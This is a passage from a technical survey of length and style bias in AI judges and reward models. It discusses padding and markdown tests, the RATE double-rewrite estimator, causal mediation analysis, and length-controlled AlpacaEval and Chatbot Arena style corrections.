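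*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) applies the definition to judges that compare two answers. Its framework, CALM, covers 12 kinds of bias. The judge picks the better answer, a language model edits one of the two, and the judge picks again. The robustness rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict stays the same. To test for length bias, the editing model had to expand an answer without going beyond the scope of the original. Across six judges, the robustness rate ranged from 88.4% for Qwen2 to 97.7% for GPT-4o. When asked again with no edit, those two judges gave the same verdict 99.4% and 99.8% of the time, so chance explains few of the changes.

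A robustness rate does not indicate the direction of a bias, so a judge that favors padding and one that penalizes it can get the same rate. Ye and colleagues found judges of both kinds in a further experiment. The rate also depends on how far apart the two answers are in quality. In these pairs one answer was better by design, and if the usual gap were two points, a judge that added half a point to every padded answer would seldom change its verdict. Ye and colleagues suggest that such gaps explain why biases had less effect on these pairs than on pairs drawn from preference data.

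In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges of scientific ideas. They treat an idea as a combination of substance and style, and reason that changing only the style should barely change the score. A language model rewrote 600 ideas from conference papers in styles such as verbose, overconfident and visionary. Their Style Bias Index simplifies to the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a plain paraphrase. It averaged 0.566 points across four general-purpose judges. Because the index ignores the sign of each difference, random variation between two scorings also raises it.

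A low index can also mean that a judge doesn't distinguish strong work from weak. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had an index of only 0.078 when the prompt included background literature, but it never scored the stronger of two versions of an idea above the weaker one. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would satisfy the invariance equation, so they also require scores to rise when an edit adds substance and fall when it introduces a flaw.

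### When presentation is part of quality

Ji and colleagues' judges scored each idea for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Style moved the clarity score most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility at 0.702. Clarity is largely a property of the presentation, so the clarity score should go up when a rewrite makes an idea easier to understand. But confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out, so it shouldn't change the feasibility score. An index that averages over these dimensions therefore mixes appropriate score changes with errors.

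One remedy is to choose questions for which the premise is plausible. Ye and colleagues tested length only on mathematics and science questions, reasoning that style should not affect the quality of such answers. This is true by definition if quality means only that the calculation is right. But the robustness rates then apply only to that kind of judging, not to judging advice or essays.

### Padding, truncation and markdown

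In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tests this more directly. He built 375 controlled pairs and ran them between April and June 2025 on five judges then in use. Some pairs test whether judges prefer the first answer or a particular model's writing, and the others concern length and formatting.

The length test used 50 pairs, each containing a base answer (64 words on average) and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded without adding new facts (178 words on average). The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length.

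| Judge | Padding score | Preferred the complete answer to the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The paper's tables show a positive padding preference for three of the judges, although one passage describes it as negative for all of them. A judge can pass the truncation test just by counting words, but the truncation and padding columns together suggest that Llama and the Gemini models give some credit for length itself, while GPT-4o and Claude give little or none.

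With 50 pairs, the standard error of a padding score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 may reflect no preference. In 16 of the pairs, the answer meant to be longer was shorter than the base. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one. The scores also depend on the prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step and use a rubric, and saw each pair in both orders, GPT-4o's padding score rose to +0.28 and Claude's to +0.14.

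The scoring rule counts a tie as the correct verdict on every padded pair, which assumes that padding should not affect the verdict. But the paper's discussion also accepts a weak preference for the unpadded answer as a sign of sensitivity to quality, and cites Claude's results as the clearest example. They can't both be right, because the correct verdict depends on whether padding makes an answer worse.

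For formatting, Soumik put the same content into markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, and into plain prose. Each of 50 pairs appeared in both orders. The overall preference for markdown, on the same scale from −1 to +1, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. It varied a good deal by topic:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
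|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

All five judges favored markdown least in creative writing. A judge responding to readability could produce much the same pattern, since lists and headings help with a technical explanation but get in the way of a story. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of markdown in technical answers. The invariance definition still counts every non-zero figure in the table as bias.

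To find out whether the advantage was real, Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, Llama 73%, Claude 83%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. The paper concludes that four of the judges are biased and that GPT-4o roughly matches human readers.

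This check replaces the invariance definition with one that treats bias as a departure from what people prefer. Even under that definition, a gap between the judge's rate and readers' rate doesn't necessarily show bias. Suppose that for every pair, 57% of readers would prefer the markdown version. A judge trying to pick the version most readers prefer should then choose markdown every time, and a rate of 97% would be nearly perfect. However, the two annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. That suggests there was often no shared preference, and that a tie would have been the better verdict. With two annotators, 30 pairs and a margin of error of 13 percentage points, the study can't show which reading is right, but it does make it unlikely that the Gemini models' near-unanimity reflects a strong preference among readers.

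### Why length never changes alone

An auditor can swap the order of two answers without changing either one, but can't change an answer's length without also changing its content or quality. Added words either tell the reader something useful, which changes the content, or pad the answer, which makes it worse for anyone who values their time. Likewise, shortening an answer removes either something useful or something superfluous.

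The edits in these studies differ in how much substance they add beyond padding. Ji and colleagues' verbose style expands an idea "with additional detail", and a separate edit, called enriched, adds substantive information. Deciding when a detail becomes substantive takes judgment. The study's annotators judged that the verbose version preserved the substance in 92.5% of 40 pairs and had the same quality in 90%. So even after careful prompting, about one pair in ten didn't satisfy the premises. If those changes in quality mostly went in one direction, even a perfect judge's scores would shift on average.

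Translation makes it easier to study the two kinds of lengthening separately, because the source text determines what there is to say. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2025) examined models that score a translation without a reference translation. It defines length bias as the difference between predicted and true quality at a given length. Each comparison was designed to keep true quality constant, so an unbiased score should not have moved.

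One experiment increased the amount of correct content by joining consecutive segments of a document into longer passages. The documents were error-free professional translations from English into ten languages. Each segment was a sentence or two long, and the passages contained one to five segments. All six scoring models scored the five-segment passages lower than the one-segment passages in every language, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100.

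The other experiment varied the wording and kept the content the same. A language model paraphrased translations, and two professional annotators per language independently confirmed that the two versions in each pair were equally good. This left 1,759 pairs. An unbiased scorer should prefer the shorter version half the time. The average rate ranged from 40.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which more often preferred the longer version, to 60.4% for CometKiwi, a model trained specifically to score translations.

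Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experiments measure "distinct axes", and the results for one judge, Qwen3-8B, support this. It had the largest drop in the first experiment but almost no preference in the second, where it chose the shorter version 49.9% and 48.9% of the time in the two directions of translation. Whether this judge has a length bias therefore depends on what the extra length consists of.

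A flat score is the right target in both experiments because a longer passage needs a longer translation, and translating more sentences correctly doesn't make the translation better. An answer to a question, however, usually does get better with more correct and relevant points, so a judge whose score stayed flat as those points were added would be failing at its task.

### Rewriting an answer twice

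When a language model is asked to rewrite a text and change one thing, it often changes others too, such as spelling, tone or layout. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing these side effects when measuring how an attribute affects a reward model.

Suppose we want to measure the effect of length on reward, and every answer is either long or short. The effect is the average difference in reward between a long and a short version of the same answer, alike in everything else. Simply comparing the average reward of the long answers with that of the short ones can give a confounded estimate, because the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect reward. The data contain only one version of each answer, so the obvious next step is to have a language model write the other version and compare it with the original.

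To see how this single rewrite goes wrong, let a short answer have reward a and its long version a + τ, so that τ is the effect of length. Let rewriting also tidy up the text, which adds e to the reward whichever way the length changes. The comparisons, always long minus short, are then:

- Long original against its short rewrite: (a + τ) − (a + e) = τ − e.
- Short original against its long rewrite: (a + τ + e) − a = τ + e.

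RATE avoids the error by rewriting the answer a second time, back to its original length, and comparing the two rewrites. Both are tidy, so the difference is (a + τ + e) − (a + e) = τ in either case. Averaging these differences over all the answers gives the estimate. The method also gives separate estimates for originally long and originally short answers, which can differ because extra length may help a brief answer more than a thorough one.

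Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model is as likely to correct typos when it shortens as when it lengthens. The other is that these changes add to the reward independently of the attribute, so correct spelling is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

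The researchers tested RATE where they knew roughly what the effect should be. One test used an attribute that ought not to matter, whether a film review began with a vowel, and they added typos only to the reviews that did. In one example, the misspelled original had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the spelling and raised the reward to −5.6. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel left the reward at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so it gives an effect of −2 for starting with a vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

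Another test treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model. Length should have little influence on whether it calls a review positive. When the researchers selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly positive, the naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, while RATE's stayed near zero.

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with an NCSOFT model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the NCSOFT model had improved less on length than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have come to penalise complexity.

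### What the rewrite instruction decides

Double rewriting removes changes that occur in both directions, but it may not remove those that depend on the direction of the rewrite, such as changes in content. A model tends to add explanations and examples when asked for a longer answer and to remove them when asked for a shorter one. If the long version has more content than the short version, RATE's estimate includes the reward for that content as well as any reward for length itself.

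To test length, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter without changing anything else. This can't be done exactly, so the rewrites were compromises. In one example, a short answer listed the advantages of solid-state drives in note form. The longer version added some explanation, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the result still explained that the drives suit compact devices. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the original 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer version gives a length effect of 0.040, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.010. Some of the gap between these estimates comes from tidier formatting, but some may come from added content that survived the shortening and so cancelled out.

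Part of the gap between the naive and RATE estimates on real reward models is the confounding that RATE was meant to remove. Another part may be a legitimate reward for content that long answers usually contain and that the rewriting model did not add or remove. A reward model can therefore have a small RATE estimate and still strongly favour naturally long answers, for good reasons.

The wording of the instruction determines which effect the experiment measures. Reber and colleagues make this point about helpfulness. Asking for a more helpful answer and asking for a more helpful answer with additional relevant information produce different rewrites, and in effect these are different attributes. With Judge 1 from the running example, whose score is 2C + 0.5L, three instructions would give three results for each extra hundred words:

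| Instruction to the rewriting model | Needed points added | Change in Judge 1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen by covering more of what the reader needs, at the usual rate | 1 | +2.5 |
| Lengthen without adding any information | 0 | +0.5 |
| Lengthen and change nothing else, if the model slips in some content | 0.4, say | +1.3 |

Each figure could be an accurate estimate. If an auditor reports only the change in score, without the instruction and some check on what the rewrites added, readers cannot tell which figure it is.

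### The perfect judge fails again

We can apply the invariance definition to all three judges using the instruction that comes closest to meeting its premises. An editor adds 100 words of padding to a 200-word answer that covers three needed points, so L rises from 2 to 3 and C stays at 3.

| | Before padding | After padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (2C − 0.5L) | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Judge 1 (2C + 0.5L) | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
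| Judge 2 (C + 0.5L) | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Judge 3 (same as quality) | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

All three scores move, so all three judges are biased by this definition, including Judge 3, which is never wrong. An unsigned measure, such as the Style Bias Index, would rate them equally biased. A signed measure would separate Judge 3 from the others, but its correct penalty for wasting the reader's time would appear as a bias towards short answers. A judge that scored answers by 2C alone would count as unbiased, although it would overrate the padded answer by half a point relative to the original.

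The faulty premise is that quality depends only on content. In the running example, it also depends on the reader's time. If the quality standard were 2C, padding would not change quality, Judge 3 really would be biased against length, and the definition would classify all three judges correctly. Whether a score should stay the same when C is fixed therefore depends on the quality standard, which the invariance equation doesn't include.

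Holding C fixed isolates a direct effect of length on the score, the part that doesn't pass through the points covered. This test can't detect errors in how a judge values those points. Judges 1 and 2 both get +0.5, even though Judge 2 gives each needed point only half the credit it deserves. To find that error, an auditor would have to add or remove points, as Ji and colleagues did with their enriched and flawed ideas.

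## Splitting the effect: direct and mediated influence

Mediation analysis splits the total effect of a cause into a direct effect and an effect that passes through a mediator, so an auditor can accept one part as legitimate and call the other bias. For length, the analysis covers both the judge's response to extra words, which a padding test measures, and its credit for the points that extra words usually bring. The suspect part depends on what the auditor treats as the cause, and researchers have applied the method to AI judges in two opposite ways.

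### Controlled and natural effects

Let S(l, c) be the score an answer would get if it had length l and covered c needed points, and let C(l) be the number of points it would cover at length l. When length goes from 0 to 1, the effects are as follows, with E standing for the average over answers:

- Total effect = E[S(1, C(1)) − S(0, C(0))]
- Controlled direct effect at c = E[S(1, c) − S(0, c)]
- Natural direct effect = E[S(1, C(0)) − S(0, C(0))]
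- Natural indirect effect = E[S(0, C(1)) − S(0, C(0))]

The controlled direct effect measures the effect of lengthening answers when every answer is held at the same chosen number of points. The natural direct effect instead holds each answer to the points it had at its original length. The natural indirect effect measures what happens when an answer stays at its original length but gets the points that lengthening would have brought.

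Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, set out this scheme, but the natural direct effect is older. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined it in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it. Pearl presents it as a translation of an American court's test for discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. For sex and hiring, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them, with the men's qualifications unchanged.

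Judge 1 in the running example scores answers by 2C + 0.5L, so a unit of length has a direct effect of 0.5 under either definition. The definitions come apart when the value of length depends on content. Suppose the judge's score is instead

S = 2C + 0.5L + 0.3LC.

Let L = 0 now stand for a one-line reply, which covers one needed point on average, and L = 1 for a reply a hundred words longer, which covers two. The judge's scores for the four combinations are:

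| | One point covered | Two points covered |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| L = 1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

The controlled direct effect is 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8 with the number of points covered held at one, and 5.1 − 4.0 = 1.1 with it held at two. The natural direct effect is 0.8, because the short reply covers one point on average. The natural indirect effect is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, and the total effect is 5.1 − 2.0 = 3.1.

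An auditor who estimates only one kind of direct effect can miss a bias. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when a doctor gives him the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, since without treatment he takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect is positive if he takes aspirin regardless of treatment. A judge might likewise reward extra words only in answers that already cover several points. If the auditor pads answers that cover few points, the scores won't change, and the judge will look unbiased.

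### The remaining 0.3

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 2.8, which is 0.3 less than the total. The difference comes from the interaction term. This judge gives a needed point 2.0 in a short reply and 2.3 in a long one. When a reply grows in the ordinary way, it gains the point and the length together, so the judge gives the point 2.3. The natural direct effect adds only the length and the natural indirect effect adds only the point, so neither includes the extra 0.3.

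Interaction can account for an entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition reports interaction separately. With an answer that covers no points as the reference, and the formulas given in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the judge's 3.1 divides into:

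- 0.5 for length in an answer with no points (the controlled direct effect)
- 0.3 for length interacting with the point the reply already had (the reference interaction)
- 0.3 for length interacting with the point it gained (the mediated interaction)
- 2.0 for the gained point alone (the pure indirect effect)

Many analysts instead choose definitions that make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) define the indirect effect with the cause at its new value. Here that gives an indirect effect of 5.1 − 2.8 = 2.3, which together with the direct effect equals the total of 3.1.

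This choice matters if the auditor regards the route through content as legitimate. An indirect effect of 2.3 includes the interaction of 0.3, so the auditor excuses it along with the rest of that route, while an indirect effect of 2.0 leaves it unexplained. A point may deserve more credit in a longer answer if the extra room allows a proper explanation, but if the point is worth the same to the reader either way, the 0.3 is a mistake by the judge. Neither definition settles which is true, so it is safer to report the interaction as a separate number.

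### Two causal graphs with opposite suspects

In the analysis so far, length is the cause and the needed points are the mediator. The arrows run from length to points, from points to score, and from length directly to score. A longer answer earns its credit through the points, so the direct effect is the suspected bias.

Benchmarks that rank models usually start from a different graph, in which the cause is the identity of the model that wrote the answer. The model affects the score through the usual length of its answers, which is now the mediator, and through everything else about them. The benchmark is supposed to measure the direct effect of the model, while the effect through length is suspected of being bias.

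"Direct effect" thus refers to the bias in one analysis and to quality in the other. The arrow from length to score in the model graph contains both routes of the length graph, including the legitimate one through needed points. A benchmark that blocks everything passing through length therefore blocks some legitimate influence along with the bias.

The model graph also fits other uses of AI judges. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of employees at the retailer Gap write a plan with an AI assistant. Some pairs had to follow a protocol in which they talked on a call and then had the assistant draft the plan from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22. Plans written under the protocol scored 4.96 points lower and averaged 454 words, compared with 740 for the others. A mediation analysis attributed 1.61 points of the difference,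 about a third, to word count and 3.34 to everything else.

Farach and colleagues treat the part of the effect due to word count as a sign that the grader may have penalized concise plans. But the rubric awarded up to six points for the opportunities a plan identified and up to six for the risks, and listing more of either takes more words. Some of the 1.61 may therefore be a fair penalty for plans that covered less.

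### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known use of the model graph is a 2024 revision of AlpacaEval. In this benchmark, models answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answer. Developers had found that they could raise the win rate by making their models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They call length an "undesirable" mediator and describe the model's remaining effect as the quality they want to measure.

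They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / sd(Δ)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and φ is the weight the regression gives it. Because tanh flattens out at large values, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction x, written γ_x. To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length term to zero, keeps the others, and averages the predicted probabilities. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 70% into 30%.

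Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to verbose | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
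| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The baseline model's swing shrank the most, from 41 percentage points to 10. The older GPT-4's swing fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. The correction also raised the models' win rates, and the swings became smaller relative to those rates. The average relative variation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

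The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also favor surface features. The higher correlation suggests that the judge favored wordy models more than human voters did, and so was biased relative to them.

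A model's developer can also exploit the correction by cutting most of the model's answers down to a few characters and leaving only the excellent ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The cut answers lose, but the regression attributes the losses to their shortness and predicts that the model would usually win if its answers were longer. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model before it attributes them to length. The length-controlled win rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one.

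### Credit for content that needed the words

The regression has no term for content, so φ includes the effect of everything that tends to come with length. In the running example, suppose a model and the baseline are equally skilled and cover points at the usual rate, but the model writes 100 more words on average. Its answers are then better by 1.5, and Judge 3, which is never wrong, scores them 1.5 higher.

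Suppose we fit a linear version of AlpacaEval's regression to Judge 3's scores. The difference in length varies from question to question, and the score difference rises by 1.5 for every additional hundred words. The regression therefore attributes the whole score difference to length and none of it to the model. Setting the length term to zero makes the two models tie, so the correction removes all of a real advantage even though the judge made no error.

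A tie is the right result for comparing the models' underlying abilities, provided users can ask for any length they like, but the wrong one for finding out which model's answers, as written, serve readers better. Dubois and colleagues had the first purpose in mind. They argue that users usually think of a benchmark as evaluating a model, and that changing the prompt shouldn't alter the result much.

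Hu and colleagues tested the correction against people's preferences. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo in several ways and compared its answers with those of the same model without a special prompt:

| Prompt | Win rate with human raters | Judge's ordinary win rate | Judge's length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

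Length-controlled win rates were far higher than human win rates for concise answers and far lower for the richest answers. The ordinary win rate was closer to the human one in every row. Between the concise and the detailed prompt, the human win rate rose by 50.8 points and the judge's by 49.9, so in this comparison the judge responded to length and the content that came with it almost exactly as much as people did.

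These results are compatible with the better correlation with Chatbot Arena. A ranking of different models includes some that developers had trained to write at length, perhaps because AlpacaEval rewarded it, and discounting length corrects for that. But when one capable model is told to be brief, it leaves out material that readers wanted, and discounting length hides that loss. In the last row, the model and the baseline are the same, so a win rate near 50% is correct if the purpose is to compare models but badly wrong if it is to compare answers.

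Hu and colleagues propose splitting the quality that an evaluator perceives into two components, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer contains that the instruction doesn't already determine. They assume quality is proportional to the sum of the two components.

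In the supporting experiments, they varied one component and tried to hold the other steady. Prompts for biased, illogical or toxic answers lowered the win rate although information mass stayed about the same, and a prompt for logical answers raised the win rate. These results support the idea that both components matter, but they aren't a mediation analysis because they don't estimate how much of length's effect passes through either component. The components also aren't clearly separated, because answers full of broad, unrelated details count as low in desirability, even though irrelevant detail is one of the main things that makes answers longer.

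Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, replaces the regression with matching. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and each answer is compared with a reference from its own range. The judge's win rates then differed from people's by about one percentage point on average. But matching also lowered the win rate that people gave the richest answers, from 66.7% to 58.9%, because those answers were now compared with longer references. AdapAlpaca therefore avoids the regression's false predictions but still removes some of the credit that people give for saying more.

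### Models that never write short answers

To estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, one needs some answers from it of about that length. Statisticians call this condition positivity or overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) objects that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression still produces an estimate, but only by extrapolating its fitted curve into a range where it has no data.

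They suspected this in one of their own results. After they trained a model on a stronger model's answers, it wrote 1,883 more characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate looked much too high given its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with known correct ones. They didn't confirm the cause. They suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers until the lengths overlap. This supplies the missing data, but answers written under a length instruction may differ in other ways from the model's usual answers.

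*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions can still change a model's length-controlled win rate. For one version of Llama 3, the rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on how long its answers had to be. The paper proposes stating the desired length in the test question, because many questions don't make clear how long a good answer should be. Length then becomes part of the task, and an answer that exceeds the limit has failed to follow an instruction.

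Length-controlled AlpacaEval has remained in use despite these objections. *SP²DPO* (2026), for example, reports both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rate.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style features to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into a ranking:

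P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here β is a model's strength, z lists the differences in style, and γ lists their weights. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The difference in length is divided by the combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 gives 0.02, while 20 against 40 gives 0.33.

Length had by far the largest weight. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. When Arena controlled for sentiment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control for another leaderboard of human preferences.

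Unlike AlpacaEval, which fits a separate length weight for each model, the Arena uses one set of style weights for all models. This makes a model that always writes at length less of a problem, because other models' answers help determine the weight. However, the method assumes that a given difference in length is worth the same whichever model wrote the answers. That assumption would fail if some models filled the extra space with useful material and others with padding.

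Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length may correlate with quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. Their data can't separate the two, so they planned randomized trials to do so. The results on tone include a clear case of legitimate influence. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A correction that treats tone purely as style takes credit away from models that did what the user wanted.

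It is also harder to say what the correction removes on the Arena. AlpacaEval's judge is a substitute for human raters, so one can compare its preference for length with theirs. The Arena's votes are themselves human preferences, so calling part of them a distortion requires a standard of quality other than what people chose.

### What editing can secure

Mediation effects depend on quantities that ordinary data don't contain, such as the score of a long answer that covers only the points of its short version. One can estimate them from ordinary data only under strong assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. After allowing for the variables the researcher has measured, there must be no common cause of:

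- the cause and the outcome
- the mediator and the outcome
- the cause and the mediator.

The fourth assumption is cross-world independence, which concerns two situations that can't both happen to the same case. Overlap is a further requirement.

An experimenter can meet the conditions on common causes of length by choosing at random which answers to lengthen, because the writing model's ability then can't influence both an answer's length and its score. But the points and the score can still have common causes. For example, a clear thinker may cover more points and also write sentences that a judge likes. To rule this out, the experimenter has to set the points as well, by adding or deleting them at a fixed length. The study at Gap illustrates this problem, because nobody set the mediator. Many pairs following the protocol couldn't connect for their call, and the lost time could have made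 their plans both shorter and worse.

Editing also helps with overlap, because an editor can shorten a wordy model's answers or expand a terse one's. Some combinations are still impossible, such as a ten-step proof in two lines.

Cross-world independence requires that the score an answer would get at length 1 with a given number of points be unrelated to the number of points it would cover at length 0. Andrews and Didelez show with a medical example how this can fail even without an ordinary confounder. They imagine a gene that slows people's walking if they don't have knee surgery, and lowers their quality of life by worsening their scars if they do. Something similar could happen with questions on a tangled subject, where short answers would leave points out and long ones would cover everything but lose marks for reading badly.

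Without cross-world independence, the data may not even determine the sign of the natural direct effect. Suppose half of short answers contain the key point and a judge approves 60% of short answers. Among long answers, it approves 40% of those without the key point and 90% of those with it. Under cross-world independence, the natural direct effect is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% − 60%, or 5 percentage points. Without that assumption, the effect could be anywhere from −20 to +30 points, using the bounds given by Andrews and Didelez.

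A medical researcher could check the independence assumption only with what Andrews and Didelez call a "crossover trial without carryover effects", which means observing a patient under treatment, restoring everything to its earlier state, and observing the same patient untreated. This is rarely possible with people, but an AI judge that starts each call afresh has no memory of the other versions of an answer. An experimenter can count the points in a short answer, pad it without adding any, and score both versions. The average difference in score is the natural direct effect for those edits, and measuring it this way doesn't require the independence assumption. To measure the natural indirect effect, the experimenter fits the points of a longer version into the original length.

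The accuracy of these measurements depends on the quality of the edits. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can say how to carry out the intervention. Besides the usual side effects of rewriting, an editing model may add different points than the original writer would have. Padding can also make an answer less clear, and the measured direct effect then includes any penalty for the lost clarity. Whether to include that penalty depends on which routes of influence the direct effect is meant to count.

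In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used editing to check an explanation suggested by correlations. They had old and new versions of three judge models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The gap between Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's scores varied reliably from proposal to proposal, with Gemma 4's scores relatively higher for longer proposals. A handful of features, including length, accounted for 46% of the variation in the gap.

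The researchers then used a language model to edit the 24 proposals whose gaps were furthest from the average. One edit shortened each proposal to about 69% of its length while keeping the technical claims and numbers. A separate edit removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis and left the length almost unchanged. If length or rhetoric had produced the gap, editing it should have changed the gap. Shortening changed the gap by 0.02 standard deviations and the second edit changed it by 0.04. The data rule out effects larger than about 0.2.

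The test was exploratory and covered one pair of judges. Because the compressed proposals kept their claims, the newer version may have been responding to the additional content of longer proposals. The test also does not rule out a length bias that both versions share, because such a bias would cancel out in the gap between them.

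## Allowing some causal routes and forbidding others

A direct effect can combine legitimate and illegitimate influences. A padded answer may lose credit because it takes longer to read and gain credit because it looks like hard work, and a padding test measures only the sum of the two. Path-specific effects separate these influences. An auditor marks each causal route from length to the score as allowed or forbidden, and counts only the effect through the forbidden routes as bias.

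### Changing length along some routes only

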